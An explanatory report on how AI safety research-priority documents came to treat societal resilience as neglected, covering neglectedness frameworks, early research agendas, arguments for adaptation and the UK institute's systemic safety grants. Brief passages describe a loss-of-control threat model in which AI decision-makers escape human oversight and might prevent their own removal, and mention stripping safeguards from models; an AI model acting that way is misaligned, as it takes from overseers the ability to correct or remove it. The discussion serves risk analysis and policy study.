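# How AI safety research-priority documents came to flag societal resilience as neglected

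## Societal resilience, priority documents and three meanings of neglect

In AI safety, societal resilience is the ability of the systems a society depends on, such as hospitals, power grids, banks, laboratories and public administrations, to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms linked to artificial intelligence. This definition follows the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Most work on the risks of advanced AI has focused on the AI system itself, on how developers train it and who gets access to it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) noted this imbalance and argued for more attention to the surrounding society.

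International documents on research priorities have since given societal resilience more space. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covered resilience research in one paragraph, at the end of a chapter on controlling AI systems. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report devoted a full section to it, and in July *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Casper, Mindermann and Galeev as lead writers, made it one of four main areas. This added coverage does not prove that anyone had neglected the field before, and "neglected" can mean at least three things.

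### Prevention and resilience

Prevention covers the measures that stop an AI system from causing or enabling harm. For example, if a criminal group asks an AI model to write code that breaks into a hospital's computers and locks the patient records for ransom, the model can refuse, or the company that runs it can close the group's account.

Resilience starts from the assumption that the group finds help anyway, perhaps from a freely downloadable model whose safeguards someone has removed. The hospital can still resist the attack if its technicians have already patched the flaw that the code exploits. If the attackers get in, an incident response team helps the hospital absorb the attack by disconnecting the infected machines while the wards carry on with paper. Staff then recover the records from offline backups. Afterwards the hospital adapts by reporting what happened and changing its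 systems, and other hospitals close the same gap.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish prevention from adaptation by where each acts in a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Prevention, which they call "capability-modifying" intervention, acts on development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later stages. It can make the dangerous use harder or riskier for the attacker, for instance through agreements between states to prosecute cyberterrorists. It can also block the initial harm, as patching does, or limit the damage, as backups do. They use "resilience" only for a society's capacity to keep adapting in this way, which is narrower than the definition in the International AI Safety Report.

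The line between resilience and prevention is less clear than the hospital case suggests. Bernardi and colleagues include investment in making AI systems act as people wish among the defences against losing control of AI decision-makers, but most researchers would class that work as prevention. Total spending on resilience therefore depends on whether such work is counted.

Some resilience measures are defensive technologies, which protect people or infrastructure against harm regardless of which AI system caused it. Examples include faster software patching and DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot or a textbook.

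Defensive technology can often be used for attack too. An AI system that finds flaws in hospital software helps both the technician who wants to fix them and the criminal who wants to exploit them. The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and a new tool can shift it either way. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain if the most advanced systems find and repair flaws before weaker, widely available systems can exploit them. The hospital would still have to install the repairs to benefit.

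Prevention and resilience are compatible in principle. Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. In an invented example, model refusals stop 90% of 200 attempted attacks, patching stops 80% of the remaining 20, and backups save the records in three of the last four. Only one attack does lasting damage, although no single layer is especially good. This result depends on the layers failing independently; a hospital that keeps its backups on the same network as its records, for example, may lose both in one attack.

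### Priority documents and what they can establish

A priority document is any text that sets out which AI safety research matters most. Its writers can list resilience as a research area, call it important, or show that it is neglected. These are separate claims that need different support. How each kind of document is produced largely determines which of these claims it can justify.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is an evidence report that reviews existing research and makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues had a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the whole report, as did senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. A review of this kind is well placed to establish that few studies have tested a measure, because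 its writers go through the existing studies. Its information about funding depends on what funders publish, so the writers refer to "known" resilience investments.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* draws on the International AI Safety Report and other attempts to rank research. It went to a steering committee and all participants in a meeting held in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and was revised over several rounds of written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. This is good evidence that a broad set of researchers accepts resilience as a priority, but weak evidence that it is neglected, because participants can agree on a priority without counting the money or staff devoted to it. The statement also covers technical research but not AI policy research, although a good part of resilience consists of institutions and rules.

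In one paragraph, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommended research on strengthening economic, biological and information security infrastructure, and called it "key" to study how institutions and norms can adapt. The paragraph did not claim that this research was neglected, since it did not compare the effort under way with the effort needed.

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did so. Respondents scored each area for importance (whether solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable advances). The two averages were multiplied to give a score for "promise". Respondents did not rate how much money or staff an area already had, so the ratings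 alone cannot support the recommendations' description of some favoured areas as "undercapitalized relative to risk". The list of 105 areas also centred on models and their immediate environment, and deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical work. Much of resilience was therefore not rated, so its absence from the top ranks does not show that respondents considered it less promising.

The remaining two kinds of document come from single organisations. A safety institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, publishes an agenda setting out what its own staff will work on. The institute may have chosen a topic because nobody else was working on it, or simply because it suited the institute's remit and the people it had hired. An agenda can show that a topic is neglected only if the staff also surveyed what others were doing and published the result.

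A grant call, a funder's invitation to apply for money, at least includes a sum. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, offered seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects on safeguarding societal systems. A call shows that one funder thought more work would be useful. If the funder also reports how many good applications it turned away, outsiders can learn whether the field lacks money or people able to spend it.

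### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Philanthropic funders use the word "neglected" in a technical sense. *Strategic Cause Selection*, which draws on articles from 2012 and 2018, describes how Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) chooses causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little attention and money it gets from others, and tractability is whether more funding would bring clear progress. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes these criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

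Neglect matters to the test because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar in a field buys less than the one before. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, turned it into a product in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Let *I* be the good done by solving the whole problem, *R* the resources it already receives, and *p*(*R*) the share of the problem that those resources solve. The good done by one more dollar is *I* × *p*′(*R*), which can also be written as

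*I* × [*R* × *p*′(*R*)] × (1/*R*).

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is the progress from a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness falls as the field grows. An extra $1 million enlarges a $5 million field by 20 per cent and a $500 million field by 0.2 per cent. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the money does about a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

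There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. Some work yields almost nothing until it is complete, so a half-finished procedure for restoring hospital records may be no use in an outage. 80,000 Hours considers diminishing returns the norm but accepts that returns may increase at very small scales. It also says neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. Research on the causes of ageing, for example, is a small field partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Coefficient Giving itself now gives more weight to importance than it once did and will fund a crowded field if the problem is large enough. Whether a funder thinks resilience is neglected therefore doesn't determine whether it will fund the work.

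### Funding, evidence and implementation

A field is neglected in funding when it gets too little money or staff relative to a benchmark. Showing this requires defining the field, adding up what it receives in a given period, and stating the benchmark. A common benchmark is spending per unit of harm. For example, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and, by Coefficient Giving's figures, gets about 100 times the annual research funding, or about twelve times as much per death.

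Spending on a problem is hard to add up. Oehlsen counts "relevant" spending, which she admits is difficult to define. Broadly, it means money aimed at the same problem through channels that the funder might itself use, and it usually excludes private investment. A hospital's ordinary spending on backups would probably not count, although those backups provide much of the protection. The total also depends on when the money is counted. A foundation may pledge $10 million, award $6 million of it to named projects and pay out $2 million by the end of the year, and someone adding up the field's funding could honestly report any of the three figures.

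Evidence neglect means that measures exist but few have been tested. Assessing it requires a list of measures, the studies of each one, and some judgement of the studies' quality. For the hospital, a useful study would compare recovery times at sites that do and do not rehearse an attack. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context. Research on disasters, climate and health does suggest that such measures help, but it is unclear how far those findings apply to attacks that AI makes faster or more frequent.

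Implementation neglect means that people know a method but have not widely adopted it. Only data on practice can establish it, such as the share of hospitals that install urgent patches within a week, keep offline backups, or have a rehearsed incident response plan. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose such indicators, including patch adoption rates and the tracking of cyber incidents, to measure how well a country could cope with AI-related risks. When they tried the framework on Australia, they could not easily tell whether the country's performance was adequate, because they had no defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries.

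The three meanings should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. A research grant can fill a shortage of evidence, but it does little for a hospital that knows about offline backups and has not bought any. An inspection or a change in insurance terms might do more. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and they trace such delays to poor shared awareness, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes a related claim about AI developers, that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and so better methods alone will not be enough. If that is right, part of the apparent research gap is a lack of incentives to use existing methods.

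### One budget, five comparisons

Funding neglect is the easiest of the three to assert, because almost any budget is small compared with some other budget. The table uses invented figures for a hypothetical country that spends $20 million a year on a public programme to help hospitals withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks.

| The $20 million set against | Comparison figure | Result | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
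| Private investment in AI | $20 billion | 0.1 per cent | Badly neglected |
| Research on making models refuse to help attackers | $10 million | Twice as much | Not neglected |
| Hospitals' own security and backup spending | $480 million | 4 per cent of a combined $500 million | A small part of a large effort |
| Expected yearly losses from such attacks | $2 billion | 1 cent per dollar of loss, where flood protection gets 5 cents | Neglected |
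| The same programme a year earlier | $5 million | Four times as much | Growing fast |

The comparison with private investment is the most striking but the least informative. Investment in AI is so large that nearly any safety budget would look tiny beside it, and the ratio doesn't show what the next dollar would buy. The comparison with losses comes closest to what the funders' test requires, but it depends on the least certain number in the table, the estimate of expected losses. If expected losses were $200 million instead of $2 billion, the programme would spend 10 cents per dollar of loss, twice the rate for floods, and the conclusion would reverse.

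Climate policy offers a precedent for comparing resilience with prevention. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance. In the invented country, resilience receives two thirds of the combined $30 million. Nobody has shown that 27 per cent is the right share for climate adaptation, let alone for AI resilience.

Real documents make the same choices, often in passing. Bengio and colleagues say that known investments in resilience are small compared with overall AI investment and limited compared with the potential scale of the risks. They give figures for overall AI investment but not for the scale of the risks.

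## Research agendas and arguments before 2025

The early AI safety agendas had no heading for societal resilience but covered parts of it under other headings, chiefly computer security and the economics of automation. From 2021 some researchers began to rate how neglected each area was, though with little evidence. In 2023 and 2024 others argued that societies should build defences before dangerous AI capabilities become common.

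### The agendas of 2015 to 2021

One of the first agendas came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on beneficial AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which AI Magazine had printed in 2015, collected research topics with input from attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used "robust" to mean that AI systems must do what people want them to. Their computer science topics were therefore about the system: proving that it meets its specification, checking that the specification is the right one, protecting it from manipulation, and keeping it under human control.

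Two parts of the agenda come close to discussing resilience. Russell and colleagues asked which policies would help people whose jobs are automated, and suggested studying educational reform, apprenticeships, the social safety net and a basic income. They also thought AI would probably feature in cyberattacks, and wanted researchers to use it to detect intruders, analyse malicious software and find exploitable flaws in other programs. They did not know whether AI would make security easier or harder in the long run, but from the standpoint of cryptography, defenders seemed to them to have the advantage, which they gave as a possible reason to pursue defence research "wholeheartedly".

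This argument for working on defence is based on tractability, meaning that the work can succeed. Russell and colleagues did not claim that too few people worked on defence, though they did make that claim about research on how well an AI system's learned versions of human concepts carry over to new situations.

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described five research problems related to accidents in machine learning (the training of software on data), such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that its objective does not mention. None of the five concerned the hospitals, power grids or institutions around an AI system.

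Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues revised and extended that list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Three of their four areas again dealt mainly with the model: making it withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring it for hazards, and giving it the right objectives. They called the fourth "systemic safety" and said it broadened the scope of the earlier work. This area covers using machine learning to reduce hazards in a system's surroundings that could make the system fail or let someone misdirect it. Hendrycks also called it "External Safety" in a note for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research.

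Cyberdefence was one of the two examples Hendrycks and colleagues gave. An attacker who finds a flaw in ordinary software can take over an AI system that runs on it, however carefully its developers trained the model. They also expected machine learning to make hacking cheaper and faster, with possible damage to power grids and other infrastructure. Attackers might then have many options at almost no cost. The proposed research included models that detect intruders, predict the next phase of an attack, or write and apply security patches.

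Hendrycks and colleagues' other example was decision-making in institutions. Nuclear weapons were technically reliable during the Cold War, yet misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to disaster several times. Similarly, a reliable AI system could still be dangerous in the hands of leaders who make poor decisions in a crisis. The researchers suggested building systems that forecast political events and testing them on past crises, using only the information available beforehand. Other systems could point out considerations that a leader had missed.

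Systemic safety overlaps with societal resilience, but its main purpose was to keep AI systems from failing or falling into the wrong hands, whereas resilience protects society even when they do. A detector that keeps intruders out of a hospital network serves both purposes, but offline backups and a rehearsed plan for working on paper serve only resilience, and the 2021 agenda includes neither. Hendrycks and colleagues said they kept to experimental machine learning research because they expected most readers to be technical, and they called policy and governance work "integral" to safe deployment. The UK institute's 2024 grant programme used a similar name, systemic AI safety, in the wider sense of protecting social systems.

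### The first ratings of neglect

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues had already given each of twelve problems one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. One point for neglectedness meant that the problem was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, while three meant that few related papers appeared regularly at leading machine learning conferences. Cyberdefence received three points for neglectedness, as did two problems in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right objectives. Of these, only cyberdefence also received three for tractability.

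The choice of conferences matters a good deal to this rating because security researchers have their own venues. The paper's references include work on intrusion detection from a 2010 IEEE security symposium and on neural networks for analysing programs from a 2015 USENIX one. A subject could therefore be widely studied at security conferences and still get the highest rating for neglect. The rating is a reasonable guide for a machine learning researcher choosing a project, but a weak indication of how much effort society as a whole puts into cyberdefence. The paper gives no publication counts with the rating and describes the table as a rough sketch.

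In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) covered much of the same ground for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. They assessed each area by its bearing on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. They used the same one-to-three-point scale and criteria, this time with a short reason for each score, and added cooperative AI, research on making AI systems better at working with one another and with people.

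| Area of systemic safety | Rating by | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cyberdefence | Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Institutional decisions | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Institutional decisions | Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

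In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks gave the top mark for neglect to seven of the twelve areas on their list, including all three in systemic safety. They evidently regarded most of AI safety as short of researchers. They rated systemic safety as no more neglected than honesty or the avoidance of power-seeking in AI systems.

Woodside and Hendrycks gave little support for their scores. For cyberdefence, they wrote only that a lack of computing power was holding security researchers back, which doesn't show how many people were working on the problem. For institutional decisions, they said that few people care about expert forecasting, let alone forecasting by machine, but did not explain why the area's score had risen by a point since 2021. They gave more concrete evidence for the detection of anomalies in a model's inputs, where the most cited paper had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, compared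 with over 10,000 for a paper on resisting attacks.

The raters also advocated for the areas they rated. Woodside and Hendrycks reported that they were developing tests for machine forecasting of geopolitical events. Specialists often know best where work is missing, so their advocacy is no reason to dismiss the ratings, but outsiders had no paper counts or staff numbers to check them against.

They listed objections to each area. One was that funders should explore cyberdefence before making large commitments to it. Another was that money for defence could pay for better attack tools unless funders strongly discouraged it. For that reason, they left out programs that break into a system to find its weak points and kept to clearly defensive tools such as detectors. They also recorded the view that, in other dangerous technologies, prevention is preferable to protection. People who hold that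 view will tend to rank resilience below prevention, even if few people work on it.

### Building defences first

In the early 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, the idea that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones. Suppose a tool for automated hacking will be widely available in three years and a tool for automated software repair in five. Hospitals would then be exposed for two years. Delaying the hacking tool by two years would close the gap, and so would finishing the repair tool two years sooner.

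Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, mainly favoured speeding up defence. His November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted all technology to advance faster (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but thought AI different enough from other technologies to deserve special care. He proposed "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) saw d/acc as combining ideas that people often think conflict, such as slowing down and going faster.

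Part of the appeal of defensive technology is political, because it doesn't require central control. Slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires someone with the power to stop others from building it, and Buterin distrusted that kind of power. Better ventilation, by contrast, slows the spread of a respiratory virus whether it came from a laboratory or a market, and the owners of a building can install it without agreeing on which AI companies to trust. The idea also reached investors. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin, it pointed listeners to a "def/acc" programme at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups.

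Buterin pointed to smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as problems that societies created and later brought under control. Critics replied that this record is less encouraging than it looks, because in each case the harm had gone on for years before the remedy arrived. Societies could react late because the damage built up slowly and left them able to act. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control might not allow that. Defences against such threats have to be funded and built before anyone has seen the attack.

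Another difficulty is that some tools help attackers as well as defenders. If the repair tool in the example above could also write attacks, the dates would matter little. Defensive acceleration therefore works best for measures that are of little use to attackers, such as ventilation, stockpiles or backups.

### Why limits on access get harder to maintain

Buterin wrote as an entrepreneur about technology in general. In May 2024, Bernardi and colleagues made a more systematic argument about AI in a paper that both Singapore Consensus documents later cited. They began by noting that better training methods and chips have steadily reduced the cost of developing AI with any given level of performance. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth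 of that. By 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each trained with more computing power than GPT-3.

If a government restricts every model above a fixed level of capability, the rule covers more developers as costs fall, eventually perhaps including private individuals, and enforcing it becomes impractical and intrusive. If the government instead restricts only the most advanced models of the day, the number of developers under the rule stays manageable, but capabilities that were once restricted become freely available as the frontier advances. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that even this second approach needs adaptation alongside it.

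Safeguards inside models have similar problems. Some developers leave them out because they can make a product worse, and people who have a copy of a model can often remove them cheaply. Models also leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Even restrictions that work block some beneficial uses. A model that refuses all virology questions may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and people trying to cure disease. A society that can cope better with misuse can allow more of these beneficial uses.

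This reasoning supports adaptation as a complement to prevention, which is all it was meant to show. It is strongest for harms that people can cause with fairly cheap models. Falling costs matter less when only the largest systems are dangerous, because few organisations can afford to build those at any given time.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, thieves might use convincing AI-written emails to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, such as by hiding employees' names and contact details or credibly threatening punishment. Defence makes the attempt fail, through staff training or a rule that nobody can open sensitive files without a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage once the thieves are inside. If the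 company has already planted false documents among the real ones, a foreign buyer cannot be sure which designs work.

The paper applies this scheme to three cases. One is election manipulation, in which someone uses AI to fake recordings of a candidate and voters believe them. Governments can criminalise such interference, and social media companies can ask for proof that a new account belongs to a human. Records of where a photograph or video came from help voters recognise genuine material. If there is strong evidence that manipulation changed the result, the authorities can rerun the vote, and Bernardi and colleagues cite precedents from Germany and Malawi.

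The cyberterrorism case concerns a small group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. State hackers had already cut off power in Ukrainian cities without AI. The suggestions, many of them ordinary emergency planning, include international prosecution, automated patching, networks through which companies warn each other of attacks, compensation schemes that spread the losses, and regular practice in restarting the power grid.

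The remaining case is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Companies, governments and armies hand over more decisions because the AI seems cheaper or better on average. Its work then becomes too complex for people to check, so they rely on other AI systems to audit it, until humans no longer effectively oversee important decisions. Regulators could forbid automation in critical roles until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new drugs. Human approval and whistleblower protections would also help, and government agencies could remove a harmful AI system from its role.

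Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how likely these threats are or how well the measures would work. The cases show that the scheme helps people think of options. They leave open which options deserve money, a question that the paper hands over to a three-step cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find and assess possible responses.
3. Put the best ones into practice, measure the results and start again.

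In a good example of acting early, DARPA and ARPA-H, US government research agencies for defence and health, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. The cycle needs information at every stage. Developers can report large training runs in advance and test models before release, and incident reports record what goes wrong afterwards. Incident reports are less dependable for AI than for smoking or climate change, because AI often contributes to harm indirectly and investigators may not notice its role.

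The paper argues that adaptation gets too little attention for advanced AI specifically, since efforts to manage more modest systems often rely on it already. Its authors knew informally of several groups working on "AI resilience" but had seen no sustained discussion in print. This is suggestive evidence of neglect at best, because they measured neither publications nor funding. The paper also mentions that Microsoft and OpenAI had just launched a Societal Resilience Fund, so some funders were already interested.

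### When attack outpaces defence

An obvious weakness of adaptation is that AI may help attackers within days, while a hospital or a ministry takes months to respond. Bernardi and colleagues offer an answer in their recommendations, although they have no separate section on the problem. Defenders could gain a head start by using the most advanced systems before comparable tools become widely available, and companies can lengthen it by releasing new models in stages.

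The head start protects users only if defenders can find and fix the flaws, and users can install the fixes, before attackers have the capability. Suppose attackers are nine months behind, repairs take one month and installation takes twelve. Hospitals would then be exposed for four months. A better AI system would hardly help, because it could save at most the one month spent on repairs. Faster installation would help much more, and it depends largely on staff, budgets and rules.

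The head start also depends on keeping the best models away from attackers for a while. One way to do this is staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues count among the preventive measures that restrict a capability's spread. Adaptation therefore relies on prevention to buy time in the cases where attack is fastest. Bernardi and colleagues themselves call restrictions on capabilities "crucially important", say that adaptation guarantees nothing, and warn that developers should not treat adaptation as licence to take risks.

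Speed matters less for some other measures. A generator keeps an operating theatre running however quickly the attacker found the flaw, and a practised team can restart a power grid after an attack that nobody foresaw. These remedies work as long as enough of society survives to use them, but Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may be permanent. Their loss-of-control case shows the difficulty best, because it relies on government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers, which assumes that people still run those agencies and that the AI systems will not prevent the removal.

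## Government safety institutes and their resilience programmes, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the month Bernardi and colleagues argued for adaptation, the UK AI Safety Institute offered researchers grants for work of that kind. The British government had set up the institute in November 2023. The government's notice about the scheme, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), states that the institute had so far concentrated on how people could misuse AI models and how the models could cause harm by accident, but that the risks to society also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which the models operate.

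The officials were admitting a gap in their own institute's work, and did not survey what universities, regulators or other funders were doing. The institute was six months old and had begun by building tests for models, so a gap in other areas of its work is not surprising.

### The Seoul announcement

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the grants, worth up to £8.5 million in total, on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, she called the programme the next phase of her plan. The institute could now evaluate models, she said, and the task was to make AI safe "across the whole of society". Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield,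 one of the institute's research directors.

The government expected to make about 20 exploratory grants first and then invite bids for more substantial projects, with further funding possible for the most promising ideas. Summerfield said the programme should generate "a huge body of ideas". Much of the £8.5 million was therefore pledged for work that nobody had yet proposed.

### What the institute asked for

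The call opened on 15 October 2024, after a general election had brought in a Labour government. The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the total funding unchanged. The government set aside £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The rest would follow "in due course as further phases are launched". The grants ran for 12 months, according to the text of the call in *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre in Cambridge.

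The institute now called the AI Security Institute defined systemic AI safety as a field that aims to understand and reduce the broader societal risks of deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. In its example of a cyberattack, capability tests measure how much a model can help the attacker, while systemic safety researchers study how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to the attack and how to make it less so, including by giving defenders advanced AI. The first phase aimed to develop an initial understanding of the risks in key sectors, build a wider research community, and identify promising mitigations to promote in later phases.

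The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* used a second example, AI-generated misinformation, to show applicants which projects were in scope. Finding ways for people to trust legitimate digital content, even when much AI output is unreliable, was in scope, while training a model to make fewer factual errors was not. The suggested topics included insurance prices that reflect AI risks, contingency plans for a sudden loss of AI services, courtroom evidence, and the management of food, water and energy. Several were defensive technologies, such as AI tools for DNA synthesis screening, early identification of pathogens and automated responses to cyberattacks.

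The guidance also included a sample problem statement about people who take medical or legal advice from chatbots, which is the closest thing in the call to an argument that researchers had overlooked something. According to the statement, earlier studies had mostly measured how well models answer medical and legal test questions, and data on how people use the answers were limited. It added that professions had no standard way to measure appropriate reliance, and that scenario exercises for advanced AI lacked the quantitative modelling common in climate science. These gaps are specific enough to check, but they concern knowledge of the risk and do not show whether anyone had tested the available protections.

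### The 20 projects

The institute had planned to confirm the winners in January 2025 and make the awards in February, but it did not announce them until 3 April. In the meantime, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

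The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced awards of up to £200,000 each to 20 of the more than 300 groups that had applied, so the total could not exceed £4 million. Over 150 outside reviewers had cut the field to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the institute chose the 20. The announcement does not give the individual amounts or say how much the institute had paid out.

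Some of the projects fit the meaning of societal resilience closely:

- Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham set out to develop ways of investigating systemic AI safety incidents and learning from them.
- Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk that it leads to public disorder.
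- Martin Thomson of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and Richard Waine of Emlyn Square worked on the safe use of AI in high-hazard environments.
- Haris Shuaib at Newton's Tree, a health technology company, led a project on integrating language models into clinical work and overseeing them there.

Other projects focused more on AI systems themselves. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford examined how AI should handle hard choices, work the institute grouped under improvements to "AI decision theory". Another Oxford team, led by Adel Bibi, worked on evaluating and certifying AI agents that operate a computer. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* presented both projects as part of an effort to make AI systems more resilient, which is a different aim from making society more resilient to AI. Several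 other projects studied how AI agents compete or cooperate, or how to run a model without exposing private data.

The £4 million is therefore an upper limit on what the programme spent on societal resilience, and the actual amount is probably much lower. None of the 20 titles mentions DNA synthesis, pathogens, software patching or the recovery of infrastructure after an attack, although the call had invited work on defensive technology. The institute did not publish the topics of the unsuccessful applications, so it is unclear whether few people proposed such projects or the reviewers preferred others.

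Fewer than 7 per cent of applicants received a grant, which suggests that the UK did not lack people willing to do the work, at least under a broad description of it. Giving the maximum grant to all 62 unsuccessful shortlisted groups would have cost another £12.4 million. But shortlisted projects did not necessarily deserve funding, and new grant schemes often attract researchers who adapt existing plans to the wording of the call.

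The AI Security Institute said the projects would produce insights for governance and practical safeguards over the following 12 months. As of 26 October 2026, the date of the latest posts, its *Updates on AISI's work* had included no summary of the projects' findings. Individual teams may well have published papers. Identifying promising mitigations was one of the first phase's three goals, but without an overall summary, outsiders cannot tell which ones it identified.

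### The rounds that were to follow

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) had two entries on a planned second phase, including one on how grantees could access the money. In 2025 staff still called the first round "Systemic Safety Phase 1" in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, a document for applicants to another scheme. Yet the posts up to October 2026 include no second call or further awards under the programme.

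However, *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, a blog post by the algorithm-auditing company BABL AI, states that the government confirmed a second phase of £4 million to £4.5 million in July 2025, with a call expected that October. The amount is plausible, because £4.5 million of the original pledge remained. The rest of the account is hard to reconcile with the institute's own record. The post uses the name "AI Safety Institute" months after it had changed, and credits the institute with a summer 2025 report on systemic risks that does not appear among the institute's posts. Until an official source confirms the second phase, the safer conclusion is that the government announced £8.5 million and awarded at most £4 million through this programme.

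The government gave no reason in these announcements for the missing round. The change of ministers is a weak explanation, because Kyle's department repeated the promise of further phases after he took office. The turn towards security in February 2025 fits the timing better. A new scheme, the Challenge Fund, may also have taken over part of the programme's role.

### How the awards compare with the institute's other grants

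The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for research on AI security. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* listed disruption to financial markets, healthcare and energy grids among the problems the fund would address, along with misuse and human oversight of AI systems. It did not connect the £5 million with the £4.5 million left over from the systemic programme. Applicants could come from any country, whereas the systemic grants required a UK host organisation.

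The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a range of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for its £5 million fund. Payments would normally come monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on agreed milestones, so they could wait a long time for the money. The government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), gives 1 August 2025 as the closing date for applications. The fund had been open since March, but the institute named it as a source of money for its new resilience priorities only eight days before the closing date. The institute's posts do not list the winners, so it is not known how much of the £5 million went to resilience.

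The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, was much larger. It funds alignment research, which is a form of prevention. The first £15 million or so came from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. In February 2026 the institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that new partners had joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, and that total funding had reached £27 million.

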